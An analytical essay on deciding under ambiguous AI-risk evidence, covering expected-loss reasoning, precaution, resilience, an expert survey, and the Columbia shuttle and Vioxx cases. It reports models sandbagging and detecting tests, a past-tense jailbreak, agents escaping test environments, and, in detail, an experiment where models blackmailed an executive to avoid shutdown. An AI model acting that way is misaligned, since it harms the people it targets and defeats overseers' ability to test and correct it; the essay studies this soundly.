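# Ambiguous and contested evidence about AI risk, and how companies and governments decide on it

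## What ambiguous evidence is and why AI dangers are hard to judge in advance

Evidence about AI risk is ambiguous when it fits both a serious danger and a harmless explanation. For example, an AI model that correctly answers hard questions about a pathogen may be able to help a beginner make a weapon, or it may only be repeating what the beginner could find in a library. A model that lies to its operators in a laboratory test may have a tendency to deceive people, or it may be continuing a test scenario that reads like fiction. The companies that build advanced AI models and the governments that oversee them have repeatedly had to use evidence like this to decide whether to release a model, hold it back, limit who can use it, or pass a law.

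The models in question are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write text and code, answer scientific questions and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little human oversight. Researchers have documented some of the harm from these models, such as scams and fake intimate images, and few people dispute it. The evidence is ambiguous for larger dangers that have mostly not happened yet: AI help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on a new scale, and *loss of control*, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

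### Four ways for a danger to be unclear

Evidence is contested when informed people disagree about what it means or how reliable it is. A lot of evidence is both ambiguous and contested, but some is only one of the two. Everyone may agree that a test result could mean either of two things, which makes it ambiguous but not contested. People may also dispute a result that each side finds clear, because they draw opposite conclusions from it.

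Economists also distinguish *risk*, where people can estimate the probabilities, from *uncertainty*, where nobody can estimate them reliably. They usually trace the distinction to Frank Knight's work of 1921. A car insurer deals with risk. It does not know which of its drivers will crash next year, but it can set a price using the records of millions of drivers. Losing control of an AI system is an example of uncertainty, because nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate a yearly rate.

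When people call the evidence on an AI danger unclear, they may have any of four doubts in mind.

Companies and governments may doubt whether a danger exists at all. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts prepared for governments, describes one such case. In 2025, several companies' tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies added safeguards even though nobody had shown that the danger was real.

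People may accept that a danger is real without knowing how large it is. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), published on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of cyberattacks. AI systems can help with certain cyber tasks, but nobody can estimate how much that will raise the number or severity of attacks across an economy, partly because defenders get the same tools.

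It may be unclear when a danger will arrive. Some experts think the danger from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control is decades away, while others expect society-wide harm within a few years, according to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025).

Evidence can also be ambiguous when something has already happened but its cause is unclear. Bengio and colleagues found signs that demand for early-career workers had fallen in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing, while overall employment showed no effect. AI may have caused the fall, but so may many other things. Tracing harm from a particular system involves looking at the company that trained the model, the firm that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed it and the user.

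Settling one of these doubts does not settle the others. A company that proves its model can write working malware still knows very little about how many attacks will follow or when. This is also why one person can call a finding strong evidence, another can call it weak, and both can be right, because they are using it to answer different questions.

### The evidence dilemma

This forces a choice on governments that Bengio calls an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early, on little evidence, may impose measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. Policymakers who wait for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or may find that no measure works any longer, for instance after a sudden leap in AI capabilities. A *false alarm* is action against a danger that was not real, and a *miss* is a failure to act against a real one. The 2026 edition adds that a poor early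 measure can become entrenched, so a false alarm may go on costing money long after everyone has recognised it.

In July 2026 the first scientific panel on AI that the United Nations has commissioned, which has 40 members, put the matter much the same way: governments that hold out for complete certainty may respond only after serious harm, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. (Bengio co-chairs that panel too, so it is less of a second opinion than it looks.)

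The obvious response is to go and get better evidence. There are at least four reasons why that is slow and difficult.

One reason AI dangers are hard to judge in advance is that tests predict real use poorly. An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, which companies usually run before release. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between results on such tests and behavior in real use the "evaluation gap". Tests can overstate a model's abilities, because models can pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question by using a shortcut. They can also miss dangers. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks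 stayed about the same. In another, researchers got around a model's safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. The most worrying abilities are also difficult to test, since a full test of whether a model can help somebody develop a weapon may require it to perform some of the tasks involved.

Models also behave differently when somebody is testing them. Bengio and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test. In experiments, some models have done worse on evaluations than they do elsewhere, which researchers call "sandbagging". OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a December 2026 item on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. Even good test results are therefore ambiguous, because a model that behaves well may be safe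 or may have noticed the test.

AI dangers are also hard to judge because developers have information that outsiders lack. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but they publish only part of this, partly for ordinary reasons such as protecting trade secrets or keeping the model secure. Outsiders can hardly repeat the work when a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Companies' internal systems are also more capable than the ones the public can use, so outside researchers are often studying a model that is behind the developer's latest. *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) concludes from the UN panel's findings that society largely depends on developers' goodwill for assurance of safety, because AI has nothing like the standard, independent testing that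 medicines and aircraft go through.

Finally, studies take longer than model releases, as the 2025 safety report illustrates. The report was completed on 5 December 2024 and published in January. In between, OpenAI shared early results from a model called o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to keep in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had gained abilities since the report was written. Legislation is even slower. A major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month.

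Better evidence would not remove the difficulty entirely, because the people deciding do not bear all the consequences. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on third parties. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an ordinary market failure.

Companies and governments have devised partial solutions. One is the *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. Such commitments are common in *safety frameworks*, which are companies' policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Other schemes require a developer to provide evidence of safety before release. An unclear result allows a release under an if-then commitment, because the trigger hasn't been met, but stops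 it if the developer has to demonstrate safety first. Much of the fight over AI laws in California has been about which of these should happen.

### A worked example

Suppose, as a simplified example, that acting now causes a loss of 1 unit, and that the danger, if real, causes a loss of 100 units unless someone acts in time. If the probability that the danger is real is p, doing nothing has an expected loss of 100 × p units, while acting loses 1 unit either way. Acting therefore has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 1%. At a probability of 5%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 5 units, so acting is the right choice on these numbers even though it will turn out to be a response to a false alarm 19 times out of 20.

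Now suppose that researchers can run a study first, and that it settles the question in time with probability r. If the danger is real and the study arrives in time, people act and pay 1. If the danger is real and the study is late, they pay 100. If there was no danger they pay nothing. At a 5% danger the expected cost of waiting is therefore

0.05 × (r + 100(1 − r))

and this comes to less than 1, the price of acting now, only if r is greater than 80/99, or about 81%. For other probabilities, waiting wins only if r exceeds (100 − 1/p)/99.

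| Probability that the danger is real | How likely the study must be to settle it in time |
|---|---|
| 1% | any chance at all |
| 2% | 51% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 96% |

When estimates of the danger are low, a small increase in the estimate sharply raises how likely a study must be to arrive before it is worth waiting for. Someone who puts the danger at 2% can reasonably wait for a study that is only slightly more than 50% likely to arrive, while someone who puts it at 10% should insist on one that is 90% likely to arrive. The two may agree about everything else, including how good the study is, and the gap between 2% and 10% is small by the standards of this field.

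This example depends heavily on the assumption that nobody acts if the study is late. That is reasonable if nobody can tell when the last chance to act effectively will come. If decision-makers can tell, they can wait until just before then and act if the study is still not finished. With probability r, they learn the truth in time and incur the cost of 1 only in the 5% of cases where the danger is real. Otherwise, they incur it whether or not the danger is real. The expected cost is 1 − 0.95r, which is below 1 for every r above zero. Waiting is therefore always better when the deadline is known, provided that acting later costs no more and is as effective. The case for acting early in this example rests on not knowing when the danger will arrive.

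The other numbers are also open to argument. If the action works only half the time, the threshold for acting at once doubles to 2%, so people who worry that early measures will be ineffective need a higher probability of danger to justify them. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Two people can therefore agree on the probability and still disagree about what to do, because one thinks of the danger as an expensive accident and the other as the end of a civilisation.

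### Deciding when no probability can be defended

The calculation needs a value for p, and under uncertainty nobody can defend one. There are rules that try to manage without.

The most familiar approach to deciding under this kind of uncertainty is precaution. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to AI, this means society should not have to prove a model dangerous before restricting it. The best-known objection, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that precautions can also create serious risks. Restricting AI may delay medicines, weaken defences against hackers, or give a less careful developer the lead. A rule against every step that might do grave damage would therefore forbid both releasing a model and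 restricting it. A defender can reply that the Rio wording is much milder, since it only rules out one excuse for delay and asks that the measure be cost-effective. I think that reply succeeds, but judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires some idea of how likely the danger is.

The worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin, needs no probabilities. People following it compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the least bad. In the toy example, the worst outcome of acting is a loss of 1 and the worst outcome of not acting is a loss of 100, so they should act. But if acting meant a loss of 99, they should still act under the rule, even if the danger had only a one-in-a-million chance of being real. The economist John Harsanyi made this objection in the 1970s, arguing that anyone who followed the rule consistently would turn down a much better job in another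 city because the plane might crash on the way. The result also depends on who imagines the outcomes, since a person who can describe a catastrophe that follows from acting, such as a hostile state building the technology first, can reverse it. John Rawls, the philosopher who did most to make the rule famous, thought it suitable only where probabilities can't be known, the other options could end intolerably, and the chooser gives up little by taking the safe option. People disagree about whether slowing or restricting AI meets that last condition.

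A different approach is to prepare to withstand harm instead of trying to predict it. Régis and colleagues, writing after AI agents from several leading companies had escaped their testing environments, present a guide for policymakers that three researchers developed with support from Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. The guide's advice is to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and keep the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves. The research organisation RAND (2026), in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, also wants resilience to be the central goal of policy, and contrasts it with the wait-and-see approach to AI and the do-nothing approach to social media before it. Bo Li of the International Monetary Fund told governments in April 2026 not to lock their policy into one view of how fast AI will spread, and to prefer measures with high option value, according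 to NewsGhana's *IMF Warns Governments Not to Lock Policy on Single AI Outlook*.

Resilience measures are attractive because many of them help under several forecasts. A hospital that can run for a week without its network is better off whether or not the attacker used AI. But resilience deals with shocks from which a society can recover, and the worst AI dangers may not be of that kind. Loss of control, by definition, leaves no clear way to regain it. Budgets are also limited, so somebody has to decide which weak points to strengthen first, and it is hard to see how they could do this without at least a rough ranking of what is likely. Bengio and colleagues give resilience a smaller role, as one layer among several, because they think the other safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents. That seems about right for survivable harms, but it doesn't settle how to deal with unsurvivable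 ones.

### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an experiment that became one of the most widely debated pieces of evidence in the field. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers. They gave each model the job of handling a fictional company's email and a goal to pursue, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model learned from the messages that an executive was about to shut it down and replace it with another system, and that the same executive was having an affair. It could then send emails itself.

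In the main comparison, the company's new strategy also conflicted with the model's goal. Across 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the set-up, so Lynch and colleagues gave them an adapted version, where o3 blackmailed the executive in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

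On the alarming reading, models from competing companies, with different training, converged on a seriously harmful act when it served their goal or kept them running. But the models may simply have been completing a dramatic story that the experimenters had written, which would make the result harmless. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged several points that support this harmless reading. They had built the scenarios to leave few options besides failure and harm. They had also put the important facts close together, which may have led the models to treat them as plot details meant to be used. And they knew of no case of such behaviour in real use.

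Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of cases when it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. This counts against the simplest version of the thriller theory, that the model misbehaves because it thinks the scenario is fiction. The evidence is not decisive, because what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour. The result also suggests that a model will look better than it is in a test it recognises.

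The most careful criticism came a month later from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares the whole line of research into AI "scheming", defined as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In a famous episode from that period, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have coined a name for the swan, or she may equally have signed "water" because there was water and "bird" because there was a bird. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too freely, relied too heavily on anecdote and description, and never had a strong theory of what they were looking for. They say research on scheming should avoid the same mistakes.

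These complaints apply to the blackmail result. "Blackmail" describes something a person does intentionally. The 96% is a rate over runs of one scenario, which is closer to repeating a single case than to sampling many different situations. And unless researchers say in advance what would count as *not* scheming, they can always interpret good behavior as a sign that the model is hiding something.

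Defenders of such experiments can reasonably reply that the ape researchers needed controls and a theory because they were trying to establish that an animal had a general ability. A safety tester often has the much easier task of refuting the claim that a model always stays within its rules, which takes only one counterexample. They can add that it matters little to the executive whether the model "meant" it if the email goes out, and that a contrived situation could still arise in practice because so many people use these systems every day.

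All of that seems correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the headlines. A counterexample shows that the behaviour exists, but not how often anything like it will happen in an ordinary office, which is what a company or regulator would most like to know.

Later work at Anthropic made the picture a bit clearer. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. That training could reduce the tendency, whatever it was, is some evidence against a deep and stubborn drive. But when they trained models directly on cases like those in the test, test scores improved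 while results on separate audits did not. A developer who trains against a well-known test can therefore get a reassuring score without making the model safer, and outsiders who see only the score can't tell whether that has happened.

### How far apart the experts are

If the evidence cannot settle a question, a government may ask experts what they make of it. On loss of control the answers range from implausible to likely, with a middle group who think the chance is modest but the stakes high enough to deserve attention, as Bengio found in 2025. (There was broad agreement that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to pose the danger, and the 2026 edition, which used evidence from before December 2025, came to the same view.)

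*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a recent attempt to put numbers on such opinions, one risk at a time. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates with reasons, see what the others wrote, and may revise their estimates. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks in which they had expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that both make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

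An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused, for example, more than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. With pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
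|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment (systems pursuing unintended goals) | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

These averages hide the most relevant finding, which is that individual experts differed sharply on how likely catastrophe is. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, but that interval describes how precisely they know the panel's *mean*, not how closely the experts agreed. The experts differed more on misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, which have no historical record to base a guess on, than on risks like cybercrime.

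There are good reasons to suspect that the figures are too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated only the risks in their own field. Research on forecasting has found that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate prediction do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they set the threshold at 800 million deaths, so the comparison is poor. The financial threshold in the Delphi study is not very high, though Saeri and colleagues had raised it from $10 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. A reader who hears "a one in five chance of catastrophe" probably pictures a million deaths, while the expert who gave the estimate may have been thinking of a year of heavy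 losses for banks.

Still, putting the numbers into the toy example shows how much depends on them. On the panel's averages, pragmatic efforts lower the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points. If a catastrophe does 100 units of damage, those efforts are worth up to about 10 units. Someone who puts the initial chance at only 1%, but agrees that the same efforts would cut it by slightly less than half, would value them at about 0.4 units and consider a programme that costs 1 unit a waste of money.

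## The Columbia shuttle: how managers treated a warning they could not interpret

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth after a 16-day science mission, and all seven astronauts died. Insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and punched a hole in the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the wing from the inside. NASA staff had known about the foam strike since the day after launch but did not know whether it had done serious damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs the response, often hour by hour, from emails, logs and meeting transcripts.

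### Foam before Columbia

NASA's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew. But it shed debris from the first flight in 1981 onwards, and shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their heat-resistant tiles. Because the shuttles returned safely, engineers and managers gradually stopped treating foam as a danger and came to see the damage as a repair job between flights, which they called a "turnaround issue".

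Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge, shaped by hand, at the point where struts joined the tank to the shuttle. NASA knew that the ramp had shed foam four times before Columbia's last flight. After each of the first three losses, staff logged a formal anomaly, which they had to resolve before the next launch. After the fourth, in October 2002, managers asked for a study instead and let its deadline slip past the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's. The manager of the tank project told a flight review that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights.

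That record was weaker evidence than it sounds. If each loss of bipod foam had a one-in-ten chance of destroying the shuttle, NASA would still have seen four harmless losses in a row about 66% of the time (0.9 to the fourth power). The 112 flights also included a narrow escape in 1988, when debris, probably from a booster, knocked a tile off Atlantis. The shuttle may have survived only because a thick aluminium plate happened to lie underneath.

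### From launch to re-entry

On Friday 17 January, photo analysts reviewing the launch film saw a large object hit Columbia's left wing. They had never seen such a large piece hit so late in the ascent, and no camera had a clear view of the impact. Their chair, Bob Page, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, about getting the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. That afternoon, before anyone had analysed the strike, senior managers indicated that they saw no safety issue and that the analysis could wait until after the holiday weekend.

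Boeing engineers worked through the weekend anyway and estimated that the foam was about 20 inches long and had struck at about 500 miles per hour. Both estimates later proved accurate. The engineers put these figures into Crater, a formula for how deep debris will dig into a tile. It predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry. But engineers had only tested Crater on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece was about 400 times larger. Within its tested range, Crater overestimates damage, and it does not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. The team therefore judged that the real hole would be shallower, although nobody knew whether Crater still overestimated damage from debris that large.

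The front edge of the wing has panels of reinforced carbon instead of tiles. The engineers had a similar formula for these panels, based on tests with ice, which implied that a strike at more than 15 degrees would go through. In one of their 15 impact scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. They reasoned that foam would not penetrate because it is less dense than ice, and they concentrated on the tiles.

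Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, emailed on Sunday to ask whether the crew could inspect the wing. He got no answer. On Tuesday 21 January the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the strike, agreed unanimously that it needed pictures. Rocha asked his engineering managers whether they could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance".

The Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, had met that morning for the first time since Friday. Its members discussed excess weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera before turning to the foam strike. Linda Ham, who chaired the team, did not think the strike mattered while Columbia was in orbit, "because there is not much we can do about it". She was more interested in whether NASA's rationale for continuing to fly after earlier foam losses had been sound, since the next launch depended on it. After looking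 it up, she told her boss that it "was lousy then and still is".

By Wednesday morning Hale and another manager had asked the military what it would take to get pictures, and planning had begun. Ham called several managers to find out who had a "requirement" for them. Nobody she called had one, and she ended the effort about 90 minutes after Hale's call without ever asking the Debris Assessment Team. The team's members heard that they would have to show a "mandatory" need, but they could not do so because they needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

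On Thursday a flight director told the crew about the strike, in case a reporter asked, and assured them there was no concern about re-entry. The Debris Assessment Team presented its results early on Friday 24 January, to a room so full that engineers lined the hallway. The team stressed how uncertain the analysis was, and concluded that, within its limits, it did not show a danger to the flight. An hour later the manager who had received the briefing summarised it for Ham's team and mentioned "a lot of uncertainty". Ham asked whether this was only a turnaround issue, and he agreed that it was. Nobody asked a technical question, and the minutes omitted the discussion.

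Engineers and managers disagreed about whether to find out more, but the engineers had not concluded that the shuttle was in danger. By 27 January Rocha and his colleagues accepted the conclusion that the flight was safe, though most of the engineers still wanted pictures. Two landing-gear specialists remained worried about flat tyres, but did not consider that Columbia might break up.

### Whether a rescue was possible

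Ham's remark that little could be done was an assumption. After the accident, the Board asked NASA to test it by working out what could have been done if managers had requested pictures on the third day of the flight and ordered a spacewalk on the fifth.

The canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin air would have run out first, but could have lasted until 15 February if the crew rested more. NASA was already preparing Atlantis for a March launch, and ground staff working around the clock could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping any tests. Four astronauts would then have had five days to fly up, bring Columbia's crew across on spacewalks and take everyone home. NASA also considered having astronauts stuff the hole with scraps of metal and a bag of water that would freeze, but rated this repair high risk.

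The Board called a rescue by Atlantis challenging but feasible. It would have needed a flawless countdown and exposed Atlantis to the same foam problem. Managers would also have had to be certain of the damage before the seventh day of the flight. Ham stopped the request for pictures on the morning of the seventh day, when it may already have been too late. Granting Page's request five days earlier would have given managers a good chance of saving the crew.

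### The "ambiguous threats" account

*Facing Ambiguous Threats* (Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson, 2006) uses Columbia to explain why organisations respond weakly to unclear warnings. It defines an ambiguous threat as a sign that may or may not point to serious harm. In a 2005 book chapter, the same three researchers and two colleagues described a "recovery window", the time between such a warning and the point where nothing can be done. People can spend that time exploring what the warning means or looking for confirmation that all is well. Edmondson thinks the second response comes naturally, according to *Ambiguous Threats*, Miller's account of a class Edmondson taught on the case.

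Roberto and colleagues trace the weak response to three levels that reinforce one another: individual thinking, group dynamics and organisational culture.

People tend to favour evidence that fits what they already believe. Shuttle managers relied on Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert who told them early on that the damage would need a repair at worst. He was not an expert on the carbon panels, and nobody asked whether his confidence extended to them, even though something had gouged one of Atlantis's panels in 1992. Edmondson adds that the vocabulary was reassuring, since "foam" sounds soft and "shuttle" suggests a bus.

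Bias only partly explains the managers' response, because Ham herself noticed that the old reasoning was poor. An hour after the effort to get pictures failed, she asked whether foam was too light ever to do dangerous damage. A colleague answered "NO" and listed the ways it could. This was the right question, but the managers did not pursue it.

At the group level, the evidence concerns psychological safety, Edmondson's term for a shared belief that people can speak up without being punished or humiliated. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told investigators that they feared ridicule if they raised contrary views about safety. They considered adding a slide about the pictures to their briefing but dropped it. At the meeting on 24 January, an official reported that he had told the crew there were "no concerns" before anyone had presented the analysis.

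The main evidence about organisational culture is the long history of foam coming off the shuttle's fuel tank. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had studied the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, before which engineers had grown used to erosion in the rubber seals of the boosters. She called this the "normalization of deviance": when people see a departure from the design and nothing bad happens, they widen their idea of what is acceptable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the two accidents and found the same pattern in how NASA had treated the foam.

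NASA's leaders were also determined to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Meeting that date required ten flights in under 16 months. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but managers now required them to show that it was unsafe.

Roberto (2007), in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*, explains that nobody corrects an individual's bias when people are afraid to question one another. An account that focuses on Linda Ham is therefore misleading. Dunbar and Garud (2009), in a study of the flight, quote Vaughan's warning that people who blame organisational failures on individuals will choose ineffective remedies.

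### Vioxx

The second case in Roberto and colleagues' article is Vioxx, a painkiller that the drug company Merck began selling in 1999. In 2000 Merck reported a trial called VIGOR, designed to test whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older drug, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx were about four times as likely to have a heart attack as those on naproxen. A column in Pharmaceutical Executive explains that the result was ambiguous, because Vioxx might be harming the heart or naproxen might be protecting it. Nobody could tell which, because the trial had no placebo group.

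If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen would have had to prevent three-quarters of heart attacks to produce a fourfold difference by itself, far more than aspirin usually prevents. But there were fewer than 25 heart attacks in the whole trial, so the true ratio could have been a good deal smaller.

Merck favoured the harmless interpretation and kept selling the drug. It withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another of its trials found roughly twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes in patients taking the drug as in those taking a placebo. *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, says more than 80 million patients had taken Vioxx by then and describes the four-year delay as a failure to heed mounting evidence. But a commentator quoted by Knowledge at Wharton called the withdrawal exemplary and thought the real argument was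 whether Merck should have designed a different study earlier.

Any chance of saving Columbia's crew lasted a few days and then ended for everyone aboard. The painkiller Vioxx harmed patients one at a time, so each month of waiting for better evidence meant more harm, even if the company eventually reached the right answer. A trial large enough to settle whether the drug was safe takes years, and Vioxx was earning $2.5 billion a year.

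### Remedies, and a trial of one of them

Roberto and colleagues recommend that organisations practise teamwork under pressure, amplify weak signals by asking "what if" questions for a short, intense period, and run quick, cheap experiments. The experiments need not be scientific. The games company Electronic Arts, for instance, builds crude prototypes of a feature to see how players react.

Their best example of amplifying a signal comes from hospitals. Patients often deteriorate for hours before a cardiac arrest, but nurses may hesitate to bother a senior doctor over a vague worry. Many hospitals have therefore listed early warning signs, including a nurse's sense that something is wrong, and let nurses summon a rapid response team when they notice one. Roberto writes that many hospitals reported far fewer arrests afterwards, and that the benefits easily outweighed the costs.

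Those were mostly before-and-after comparisons. A stricter test, the MERIT trial (Hillman and colleagues, 2005), randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce such teams or to carry on as before. Staff in the hospitals with teams made nearly three times as many emergency calls, but the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was not significantly lower. Later reviews that pooled many studies did find fewer cardiac arrests, though their findings on deaths were less consistent. Encouraging people to raise the alarm therefore leads to more alarms, but the evidence that it saves lives is weaker.

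### The warnings nobody counts

Researchers choose disasters to study because they ended badly. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008), for example, draws on Columbia, Vioxx, the collapses of Enron and Barings Bank, and the attacks of 11 September 2001. In each case, one can look back and find a warning that somebody played down. But people play down warnings constantly, and nobody investigates when nothing happens. Biased thinking, timid meetings and tight schedules may be just as common in organisations that never have an accident. Without including those organisations, researchers cannot say how much any of the three levels raises the risk.

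Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people told how a historical episode ended rated that ending as more likely and believed they would have predicted it.

The objection is strong against the general theory but much weaker against the criticism of the decision about the pictures, because in this case one can estimate how many false alarms a more cautious rule would have caused. Bipod foam came off on about 10% of flights. If NASA had asked for pictures every time, it would have made about 11 requests in 113 flights, and nearly all of them would have turned up nothing serious. That is a small burden when seven lives are at stake, and the Board went further by recommending pictures on every flight. Grounding the fleet after each foam loss would have been a far greater burden, and reasonable people could have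 opposed that in 2002.

Ham's team also had reasons at the time. They worried that turning the shuttle would interrupt experiments, and thought earlier pictures had been too blurred to help. But they decided poorly, regardless of what damage the foam had done. The Board found no evidence that anyone had asked how good the pictures would be or what they would cost, and nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know.

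### Signals and noise

Historians of surprise attacks had argued about the same problem for decades. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter asked why the United States failed to foresee the Japanese attack of December 1941 even though it was reading Japan's diplomatic codes. She distinguished signals, evidence pointing to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu for the exact positions of ships in the harbour, which looks like a clear warning today, but it was also asking about ships in other ports. The army commander in Hawaii expected sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard. Wohlstetter concluded that signals are easy to pick out only after the event.

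Richard Betts drew a gloomier conclusion in a 1978 article on why intelligence failures are inevitable. He argued that the evidence is usually ambiguous and that each remedy creates new problems. If analysts always report the worst case, leaders stop listening. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate, colleagues learn to discount whatever that person says. Israel mobilised at great expense in the spring of 1973 for a war that did not come, which made its leaders slower to react when war broke out in October. Betts thought reforms could make failures slightly less likely, and that governments should also prepare to survive being surprised. Charles Perrow took a similar view of technology in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some systems are so complex and so tightly linked that accidents are bound to happen.

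Some of the replies concern the facts. The historian David Kahn argued that no intercepted message had pointed to an attack on Pearl Harbor, so the trouble was too little evidence, not too much noise. Ariel Levite compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers learned where the Japanese fleet was heading and the navy ambushed it. Erik Dahl extended this approach in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) by studying prevented attacks as well as successful ones, which partly answers the objection about uncounted cases. He found that prevention usually required a precise warning and leaders willing to listen to it.

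Columbia fits Dahl's account, in which a warning must be precise and decision-makers must be willing to listen, better than Wohlstetter's, in which the signal is lost in the noise. Analysts spotted the foam strike within a day and sent the film to hundreds of people. But the engineers had no precise warning to give, and managers who were unwilling to listen also stopped them from getting one. Betts may well be right that some failures are inevitable over a long series of decisions, but that does not excuse the managers for turning down evidence they could have obtained.

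### Threat rigidity

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, offered a different explanation of why people handle danger badly. They argued that individuals, groups and organisations under threat take in less information and concentrate control in fewer hands, and so fall back on what they have practised most. This works well when the threat is familiar but badly when it is new.

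Tests have supported part of this idea. Gladstein and Reilly (1985) put groups of management students through a business simulation and threatened some of them with heavier losses and tighter deadlines. Those groups used less information, as predicted, but did not centralise control. Prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, also conflicts with the idea in some situations, because it predicts that people facing a loss will gamble to avoid it instead of sticking to routine.

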